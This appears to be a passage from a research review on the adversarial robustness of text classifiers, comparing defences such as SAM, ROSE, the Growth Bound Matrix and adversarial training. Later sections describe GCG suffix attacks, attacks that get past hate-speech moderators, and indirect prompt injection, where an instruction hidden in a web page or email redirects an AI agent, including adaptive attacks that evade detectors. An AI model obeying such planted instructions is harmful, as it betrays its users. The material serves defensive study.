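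Zhang and colleagues support the argument with a simple linear classifier. One input feature, the robust one, usually matches the label and is hard to perturb. Each of the others carries a weak signal of average size s, which a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training with perturbations of size ε multiplies the classifier's relative reliance on the robust feature by s/(s − ε). SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². With s = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the reliance, while SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. The comparison is only rough because the two perturbations are in different units. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAM needs a much larger perturbation for the same effect.

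The benefit was larger in their image experiments. On CIFAR-100, SAM reached 25.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of image attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training with the Adam optimiser reached 3.4%, but ordinary gradient descent reached 11.4%, so the choice of optimiser explains part of the gap between SAM and Adam. Adversarial training reached 52.4% under attack, but its clean accuracy was about 20 points lower than SAM's.

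### SAM has one small test on attacked text

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews for three epochs, with ρ = 0.05. They used two attacks that search more widely than TextFooler. PSO (particle swarm optimisation) moves a group of altered texts towards the most harmful ones found so far. IGA (improved genetic algorithm) combines and mutates altered texts over several generations. For comparison, they added attacked texts to the training set of other models.

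| Training | Clean accuracy | PSO success rate | IGA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.4% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 84.6% | 17.1% | 74.5% |
| With texts from IGA | 84.0% | 22.1% | 71.7% |
| With texts from PSO | 83.8% | 16.9% | 86.8% |
| With texts from TextFooler | 83.6% | 21.1% | 72.9% |

When the results are converted to accuracy under attack, SAM raised accuracy from 65.2% to 70.1% against PSO and from 13.4% to 21.6% against IGA. These are moderate gains for twice the computation. SAM helped after only three epochs, whereas flooding helps only once the training loss is very low.

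Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding attacked texts doesn't significantly improve robustness, but they base this on an average over the three augmented models. Two of those models did slightly better than SAM under the IGA attack. SAM's advantage is that it helped against both attacks without training on examples of either.

The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and it doesn't compare SAM with PGD or FreeLB on text. No one appears to have published a test of SAM against TextFooler or BERT-Attack, or an independent repeat of this experiment. In *GA-SAM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2022) report that SAM is difficult to apply to some language tasks, especially with recurrent networks, whose gradients can change drastically. They propose a version that adapts to the strength of the gradient, but their aim is accuracy on ordinary text.

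*Beyond Magic Words* (2025) applies the idea to prompts for large language models. Its method, TARE, searches for prompts that keep working when slightly reworded. Because TARE perturbs text rather than weights, it doesn't test whether flat weights protect a classifier.

### ROSE updates only selected weights

Fine-tuning normally updates every weight at every step. *ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proposes updating only the weights that seem robust, and gives two rules for selecting them. The hope is that the model will learn fewer superficial cues, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in positive reviews.

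The first-order rule uses dropout as a cheap source of perturbation:

1. Run the same batch through the model twice, with dropout switching off different parts each time.
2. Measure how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions.
3. Compute the gradient of this difference with respect to every weight. A large value means that changing the weight would strongly affect how much the predictions disagree.
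4. Rank the weights by the size of this gradient and select those with the smallest values, for example the lowest 60%.
5. Update the selected weights with the ordinary classification gradient and leave the rest unchanged.

Dropout perturbs the model noticeably. Over the first 200 steps on SST-2, the two runs gave different labels for 12.7% of the texts, and over the first 4,000 steps the average was 4.5%.

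The second-order rule is meant to avoid sudden changes of direction. It compares the current gradient g of each weight with m, the running average that the Adam optimiser already stores:

risk = | (1 − β₁) |g| / |m| − 1 |

β₁ determines how slowly the average changes and is usually 0.9. ROSE again selects the weights with the lowest risk. But the formula doesn't match its stated purpose. A gradient equal to its running average gets a risk of 0.9, while one ten times as large gets a risk of zero. Taken literally, the rule favours weights whose gradients have just jumped.

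The ensemble version averages the two selections. If both selections count equally, a weight that passes both tests gets a full update, and a weight that passes only one gets half an update.

### ROSE's results depend on its settings

Jiang and colleagues used AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of texts that its developers altered with 14 attack methods and then had people check. They did not run TextFooler or any other automatic attack, because these often produce invalid or ambiguous texts, which inflate attack scores. AdvGLUE avoids many of these faulty texts and also the problem of extreme confidence, since nothing uses the defended model's probabilities to search for weaknesses. But the texts don't adapt to that model, so a good score is weaker evidence of robustness against a determined attacker.

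The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on AdvGLUE, averaged over five training runs. RTE tests textual entailment, and QQP tests whether two questions mean the same thing. SMART is a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output under small perturbations.

| Model and training | SST-2 | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, fine-tuning | 24.1% | 28.2% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| Base, FreeLB | 35.8% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 44.1% |
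| Base, SMART | 36.0% | 24.4% | 34.3% | 46.6% |
| Base, ROSE ensemble | 39.4% | 38.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% |
| Large, fine-tuning | 56.1% | 61.7% | 63.4% | 40.6% |
| Large, FreeLB | 59.3% | 66.9% | 62.3% | 48.2% |
| Large, SMART | 59.1% | 69.1% | 61.0% | 50.9% |
| Large, ROSE ensemble | 60.8% | 71.1% | 64.6% | 60.5% |

ROSE had the highest accuracy on every task for both models. It beat FreeLB by an average of 4 points across the four tasks on the base model and 5 on the large one. Its accuracy on unaltered text stayed close to that of fine-tuning.

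Selecting which weights to update also worked better than using the same dropout signal as a penalty. R-Drop, an earlier method, adds the difference between the two dropout runs to the loss and updates every weight. On QNLI, it raised the base model's AdvGLUE accuracy by 1.5 points, to 28.9%. Adding ROSE's selection to R-Drop raised accuracy to 40.3%.

The ensemble's lead over adversarial training depends on how it combines the two rules. An equal mix averaged 65.0% across clean and AdvGLUE accuracy for the base model, compared with 63.3% for FreeLB and 57.0% for fine-tuning. The four other mixes that Jiang and colleagues tried scored between 58.4% and 61.1%, all below FreeLB. Even a mix with 90% of the first-order rule scored only 59.9%, which is odd because that rule alone reached 64.6%. The researchers kept their other settings unchanged while varying the mix, so those settings may suit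 only the equal mix.

Jiang and colleagues call ROSE more efficient than adversarial training but publish no training times. The first-order rule needs two forward passes and separate backward passes for the classification loss and the difference between the two forward passes. This takes roughly 2.7 times as much computation as fine-tuning. The second-order rule needs only the ordinary pass and a ranking of all the weights.

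Tuning can take far more computing. Jiang and colleagues searched over 90 combinations of ten learning rates and nine selection thresholds, and they acknowledge that this requires considerable computing resources. They don't say which data they used to choose between the settings. If they used the same AdvGLUE texts for the final scores, those scores would be too high. No independent group appears to have reproduced the results.

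### The Growth Bound Matrix limits sensitivity to the input

To be robust to altered text, a classifier must keep the same prediction when its input changes slightly. An input-sensitivity penalty adds this requirement directly to the loss. Measuring sensitivity at each text takes extra gradient computations, so *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) instead calculates an upper limit on sensitivity from the model's weights.

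Their Growth Bound Matrix M has one row for each output of a layer and one column for each input. Each entry is at least as large as the steepest slope of that output with respect to that input, anywhere in the allowed range. If the inputs change by δ, output i can therefore change by at most

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

Suppose that a row of the matrix is (0.2, 0.5) and the two inputs change by 0.1 and −0.3. The output can't move by more than 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. Training adds the sum of all the entries to the usual loss:

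loss = (1 − β) · classification loss + β · Σ M_ij

The setting β controls the balance between accuracy and low sensitivity.

Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for convolutional networks (CNNs), S4 and LSTMs, but not for the attention layers in BERT. CNNs apply small filters to neighbouring words, and the limit comes from the largest filter weights. S4, a state space model, updates a summary of the text word by word using fixed matrices, so the limit follows directly from its weights. LSTMs also read word by word but control the flow of information with gates, which makes the calculation longer.

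The guarantee covers less than the paper suggests. For the bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), Bouri and Saoud compute the matrix only for the last step in each direction, although a substitution early in the text affects every later step. The matrix also leaves out the final layer, which turns the network's output into class scores. Training could therefore make a CNN's filters ten times smaller and its final layer ten times larger, which would cut the penalty by 90% but leave every prediction as easy to change as before.

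### Large gains, but no suitable baseline for BERT

Bouri and Saoud compare the method with four defences on CNNs and BiLSTMs. The table shows IMDB results for two of them, interval bound propagation (IBP) and ASCC. IBP computes the range of outputs that all allowed substitutions could produce and trains the model to classify correctly across that range. ASCC is a form of adversarial training that searches among mixtures of a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. The PWWS and genetic attacks both replace words with synonyms.

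| Model and defence | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, none | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| CNN, IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| CNN, ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| CNN, Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| BiLSTM, none | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| BiLSTM, IBP | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| BiLSTM, ASCC | 84.3% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 75.5% |
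| BiLSTM, Growth Bound Matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

The method's main advantage is that it protects about as well as the best alternative without the loss of clean accuracy that the alternatives suffer. With 1,000 attacked texts, its leads of 0.4 to 2.6 points under PWWS and the genetic attack could be due to chance, but its lead of more than 8 points under PSO is too large to be. It did similarly well on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics. On S4, the gains were smaller, and accuracy on IMDB ranged from 42.6% under PSO to 52.6% under TextFooler.

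The introduction reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above IBP. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a model provably classifies correctly under every allowed substitution. But both figures match the BiLSTM's results under PSO, which show only how often the model stayed correct against that one attack.

In the most striking result, Bouri and Saoud report that a BERT-based classifier scored 90.6% on 500 IMDB reviews under TextFooler, compared with 92.1% on clean text, so the attack almost never succeeded. BERT's weights stay frozen in this experiment, and it only supplies embeddings to a smaller network that learns to classify the reviews.

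The undefended model in the comparison is an ordinary BERT classifier with 10.3% accuracy under TextFooler. The paper gives no result for the frozen BERT and smaller network trained without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the 80-point difference comes from the penalty. Several of the competing scores, including 26.0% for PGD and 45.3% for FreeLB++, are identical to those in the DSRM paper, which suggests that Bouri and Saoud took them from earlier work.

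An attack that fails this consistently should also be recalibrated, but Bouri and Saoud report neither a recalibrated attack nor query counts that could indicate whether the search stalled.

Training the BiLSTM on IMDB took 25 seconds per epoch with the penalty and 293 seconds with IBP. The CNN took 2 seconds with the penalty and 5 with IBP. There are no timings for training without a defence, for PGD or for the BERT experiment. The penalty should take little computation for CNNs and S4, because it depends only on the weights and needs no extra passes through the network.

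No independent group appears to have reproduced these results, but the code is public. To measure how much protection the penalty adds, researchers could train the same small network on frozen BERT embeddings with β set to zero, then attack both versions after recalibration.

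## Do the results hold for other attacks, larger models and practical uses?

Researchers know little about whether regularisation works on models larger than BERT or against attacks other than word substitution. Recent studies cover other attacks, models with billions of weights and working detectors of harmful text, but they mostly test forms of adversarial training. Their results suggest that protection against one kind of attack often doesn't extend to another, and that larger models aren't reliably harder to fool.

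### Edits, paraphrases and inserted text

Besides swapping words one at a time, an attacker may succeed by misspelling them, rewriting whole sentences or inserting new ones. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained models against one kind of alteration and then attacked them with others.

Their models give each text a score instead of a class. A BERT-based retriever finds passages for a search query, a reranker with 0.6 billion weights sorts those passages, and a reward model with 3 billion weights rates chatbot answers. Scoring makes failure easy to define. A model fails if an edit lifts an irrelevant passage to first place or a bad answer above a good one, or if an inserted sentence raises the score of a text that was already good.

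Most of the defences altered each text once during training and added a penalty if the altered version scored higher than the original. The table shows attack success rates against the reranker, so lower is better. "Simple edits" insert, delete or swap characters and words. "Gradient swaps" use the model's gradients to choose replacements, and "language-model swaps" take them from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does.

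| Training | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% | 3.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Gradient swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% | 3.0% |
| PGD, one step | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% | 3.3% |
| Insertions | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
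| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 98.3% | 94.5% | 21.1% | 2.6% |
| All except paraphrases | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Training on inserted sentences stopped almost all insertion attacks but left the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Training on simple edits helped against every kind of edit but not against inserted sentences. PGD gave little protection against any attack, although a version with more than one search step might have done better. The combined training gave the broadest protection, and with it the reranker also sorted unaltered passages slightly better than it did without a defence.

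Transfer depended on the type of model as well as the type of attack, and it was better for the reward model. Training that model on insertions cut the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%, while PGD cut it to 89.0%.

The success rates are high partly because the attacks search for so long. Each tries about 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, or roughly 131,000 texts. TextFooler made about 112 queries per text against undefended BERT on SST-2. The two searches are hard to compare directly because TextFooler checks that altered texts keep their meaning, but Tamber and colleagues found that smaller searches made their models look more robust than they were. Some of the accuracies under TextFooler in earlier sections may likewise reflect how early the attack stops searching. Training on simple edits slowed the search, raising the average number of steps for simple edits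 against the reranker from 122 to 270.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) also found that perturbing embeddings can make a detector of machine-written text easier to fool. It compares defences under 16 kinds of perturbation and attack. Under A2T, which replaces words, the attack success rate was 45.5% against an ordinary fine-tuned detector and 54.6% against one trained with TAVAT, which perturbs embeddings. Virtual adversarial training, a simpler form of embedding perturbation, lowered the rate to 29.1%. But under a perturbation called human obfuscation, both methods raised the success rate from 18.4% to about 25%. Adding paraphrases to the training data made the detector easier to fool in both tests.

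Neither study tested flooding, label smoothing or temperature training. The best evidence on how these methods handle character edits comes from TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with word substitutions. Label smoothing usually helped against it too, and Flooding-X helped for BERT. Because regularisation doesn't involve training on any particular kind of edit, it can't overfit to one the way adversarial training can. It may still not protect against every kind, and an inserted sentence can add far more misleading evidence than a replaced word.

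### A cheaper search over real edits

Training on real edits avoids the gap between embedding perturbations and actual text, but finding harmful edits is slow. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) shortens the search for character edits and applies it to CLIP, a pair of networks that turns images and captions into comparable embeddings.

An existing attack, Charmer, tries more edits on longer texts, which makes it hard to run on a whole batch at once. The new method, LEAF, tries the same number on every text:

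1. Pick ρ random positions and put a space at each one in turn.
2. Keep the position where the space moves the text's embedding furthest from the original.
3. Try ρ random characters there and keep the most harmful one.
4. Train the text encoder to give the altered text the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean text.

The last step needs no labels. The researchers also rejected edits that created a new English word, because changing one letter can make a word name a different object. They chose character edits over word substitutions because substitutions often change the meaning.

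The table shows the average time to attack a batch of 128 texts. The accuracies are for AG News after training, against an evaluation attack that could change one character.

| Training attack | Seconds per batch | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Charmer, thorough version | 118.2 | 60.2% |
| Charmer, fast version | 15.2 | 60.2% |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 3.2 | 59.8% |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 1.8 | 58.3% |

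Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe LEAF as an order of magnitude faster than the fastest version of Charmer, but in their timings it was about five times as fast at ρ = 50 and eight times as fast at ρ = 20, with little loss of accuracy.

LEAF uses little compute only in comparison with other text attacks. At ρ = 50 it needs 100 forward passes per text, whereas five-step PGD's search needs five forward and five backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, LEAF's search needs more than six times as much as PGD's. However, LEAF can run its 100 passes in two large groups, while PGD has to take its steps one after another.

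Much of the benefit came without any search. With ρ = 1, the method makes a random edit, and this raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 percentage points on a larger CLIP model, compared with 18.7 points when searching with ρ = 50. Random character edits take little compute, so they would be a useful baseline to compare with flooding and label smoothing, but the paper compares LEAF only with other training attacks.

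### Do larger classifiers resist attacks better?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that size alone doesn't reliably make language models robust. They took generative models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a classification layer. They then fine-tuned each model for three epochs on 20,000 examples per task.

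Their attacks append a short string, usually nonsense, to the end of the text. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients to improve a string of ten word pieces over many rounds. On IMDB, it fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on a spam-detection task, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made even less difference among the Qwen2.5 models, where it seemed to help on IMDB and on a task about harmful chatbot answers, but not on spam.

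Howe and colleagues then applied adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 more training texts and trained the model on 1,000 texts, some attacked and some clean. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation in total, because each pass through a larger model takes more.

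These models also became more robust to some attacks they hadn't seen:

- Training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string without access to the weights.
- When GCG inserted its string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones lost more of it.
- When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

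The attacker still had the advantage at every model size. On the spam task, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually disappear if the trend continues.

This makes a defence that needs less computation more attractive for large models. Each extra search step takes roughly 100 times as much computation in a model with 11.6 billion weights as in BERT-base. But Howe and colleagues tested no defence other than adversarial training, so their results don't show whether label smoothing or flooding works at that size. BGE-M3, the largest model in Wang and Lin's benchmark, is about a twentieth as large. Label smoothing helped it, but Flooding-X hardly did.

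### Why did the 2025 benchmark leave out generative models?

Wang and Lin left generative models out mainly because they were less accurate on unaltered text. The gap was widest on MRPC, where Llama 3 scored 76.9% and BERT 84.4%. Wang and Lin argue that high accuracy under attack means little if a model makes many mistakes without one.

The comparison doesn't justify leaving these models out altogether, because BERT had been fine-tuned on thousands of examples from each task, whereas Llama 3 received only a written prompt. Wang and Lin also quote results from other papers in which generative models did better than fine-tuned ones. With five examples in the prompt, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 98% on SST2, ahead of fine-tuned DeBERTa at 95.2%, and Mistral-7B scored 88.9% on MR, just ahead of fine-tuned RoBERTa at 88.7%. Those papers may have used different test samples, but their figures suggest that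 generative models don't always do worse.

Fine-tuning closes most of the gap. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, even the smallest Qwen2.5 classifier scored at least 95.0% on IMDB, and the largest scored at least 96.5%. The undefended BERT models in the Flooding-X and DSRM studies scored 95.0% and 92.1%. These experiments also used different test samples, but their results don't suggest that a generative model classifies poorly once it has been trained for the task.

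Wang and Lin also point out that prompts and free-form answers make fair comparisons difficult. A classification layer avoids this problem because the model then returns class probabilities, as BERT does. Their concern about the amount of computation is harder to answer, since TextFooler would need more than 100 passes through a much larger model for every text. They leave tests of their defences on generative models to future work. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights would be a practical first test because it is smaller than BGE-M3, which the benchmark already includes.

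### Detecting harmful posts

People who post hate speech or misinformation have a reason to attack the classifiers that moderate social media. If a classifier removes a post, they can reword it and try again. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) review studies of such attacks in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*. In one study, look-alike and invisible characters cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. In another, 90.7% of the texts that a large language model wrote to evade a hate-speech detector got past it.

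Chai and colleagues built a detector that judges several versions of each post. A language model, LLaMA, first rewrites the post N times while trying to keep its meaning. The detector then estimates the probability that each version is harmful, and in the basic design it averages the results:

average = (p_0 + p_1 + … + p_N) / (N + 1)

Here p_0 is the probability for the original post. Suppose a disguised threat gets 0.1 but four rewrites without the disguise get 0.9 each. The average of the five is 0.74, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the threat. This depends on the rewrites removing the disguise and keeping the threat. A language model that softened hostile wording would make the post look safer than it is.

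The full system combines several detectors and learns how much weight to give each prediction. It also uses adversarial training, alternating between the detectors and the network that sets the weights. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack when detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

Chai and colleagues considered regularisation but decided that it usually protects against only one kind of attack and that its strength is hard to set. Their examples are methods that move synonyms' embeddings closer together, or that make predictions on clean and attacked texts agree. They don't mention flooding, label smoothing or temperature training in this discussion. These three methods use neither synonyms nor attacked texts, so the first objection doesn't apply to them in the same way. Their settings are also hard to choose, however, especially the flood level.

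Their alternative needs much more computation once the detector is in use. Running three detectors on each post and its four rewrites would take 15 classifications, as well as the text generation. On a busy platform, this could soon require more computation than adversarial training, which is done only once. Label smoothing would have been a useful comparison because it adds no computation when classifying a post.

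### Detecting instructions hidden in text

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction such as "send the account details to this address" in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) introduces CAD, a small classifier that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them.

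CAD uses an existing embedding model with frozen weights. For each sentence, it combines the embedding of the sentence alone with the change in the embedding of the user's request and the whole document when that sentence is left out. A small network then classifies the combined vector. An instruction to transfer money can therefore look normal when the user has asked to pay a bill, but suspicious in a restaurant review.

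The researchers tested CAD on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Fixed attacks succeeded in 59.6% of cases without a defence and in none with CAD. Against adaptive attacks, which repeatedly reword the instruction to get past the defence, CAD lowered the success rate from 52.5% to 8.0%. It also removed some harmless text that the agent needed, and the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 65.8% to 57.6%.

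Adaptive attacks, which are redesigned to defeat a particular defence, can succeed where fixed attacks fail. PIGuard, a competing detector, also stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 26.7% of the time. No published test of flooding or label smoothing on text appears to have used an adaptive attack.

CAD was tested with two forms of adversarial training meant to make it more robust. One perturbs the combined vector in a single gradient step. The other uses a language model to paraphrase the malicious instructions, without checking whether the new wording fools the detector. Both could reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to zero with a modest drop in completed tasks, though the drop was usually slightly smaller with paraphrasing.

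Paraphrasing worked here despite its poor results for rerankers and detectors of machine-written text, probably because CAD's attackers also reword their instructions, so the training resembles the attack. The benefit of adversarial training also varied between tasks. It made the agent much safer in banking tasks and barely reduced the number it completed, but in tasks on GitHub, a site for sharing code, it gave little extra protection and prevented the agent from completing many more tasks.

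Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik compare CAD with ten other defences against prompt injection, but not with versions of CAD that use flooding, label smoothing or temperature training. These would be easy to add, but they would save very little compute, because the embedding model is frozen and the gradient search has to pass only through the small network. In a detector of this kind, regularisation would therefore have to protect better than adversarial training to be worth using.
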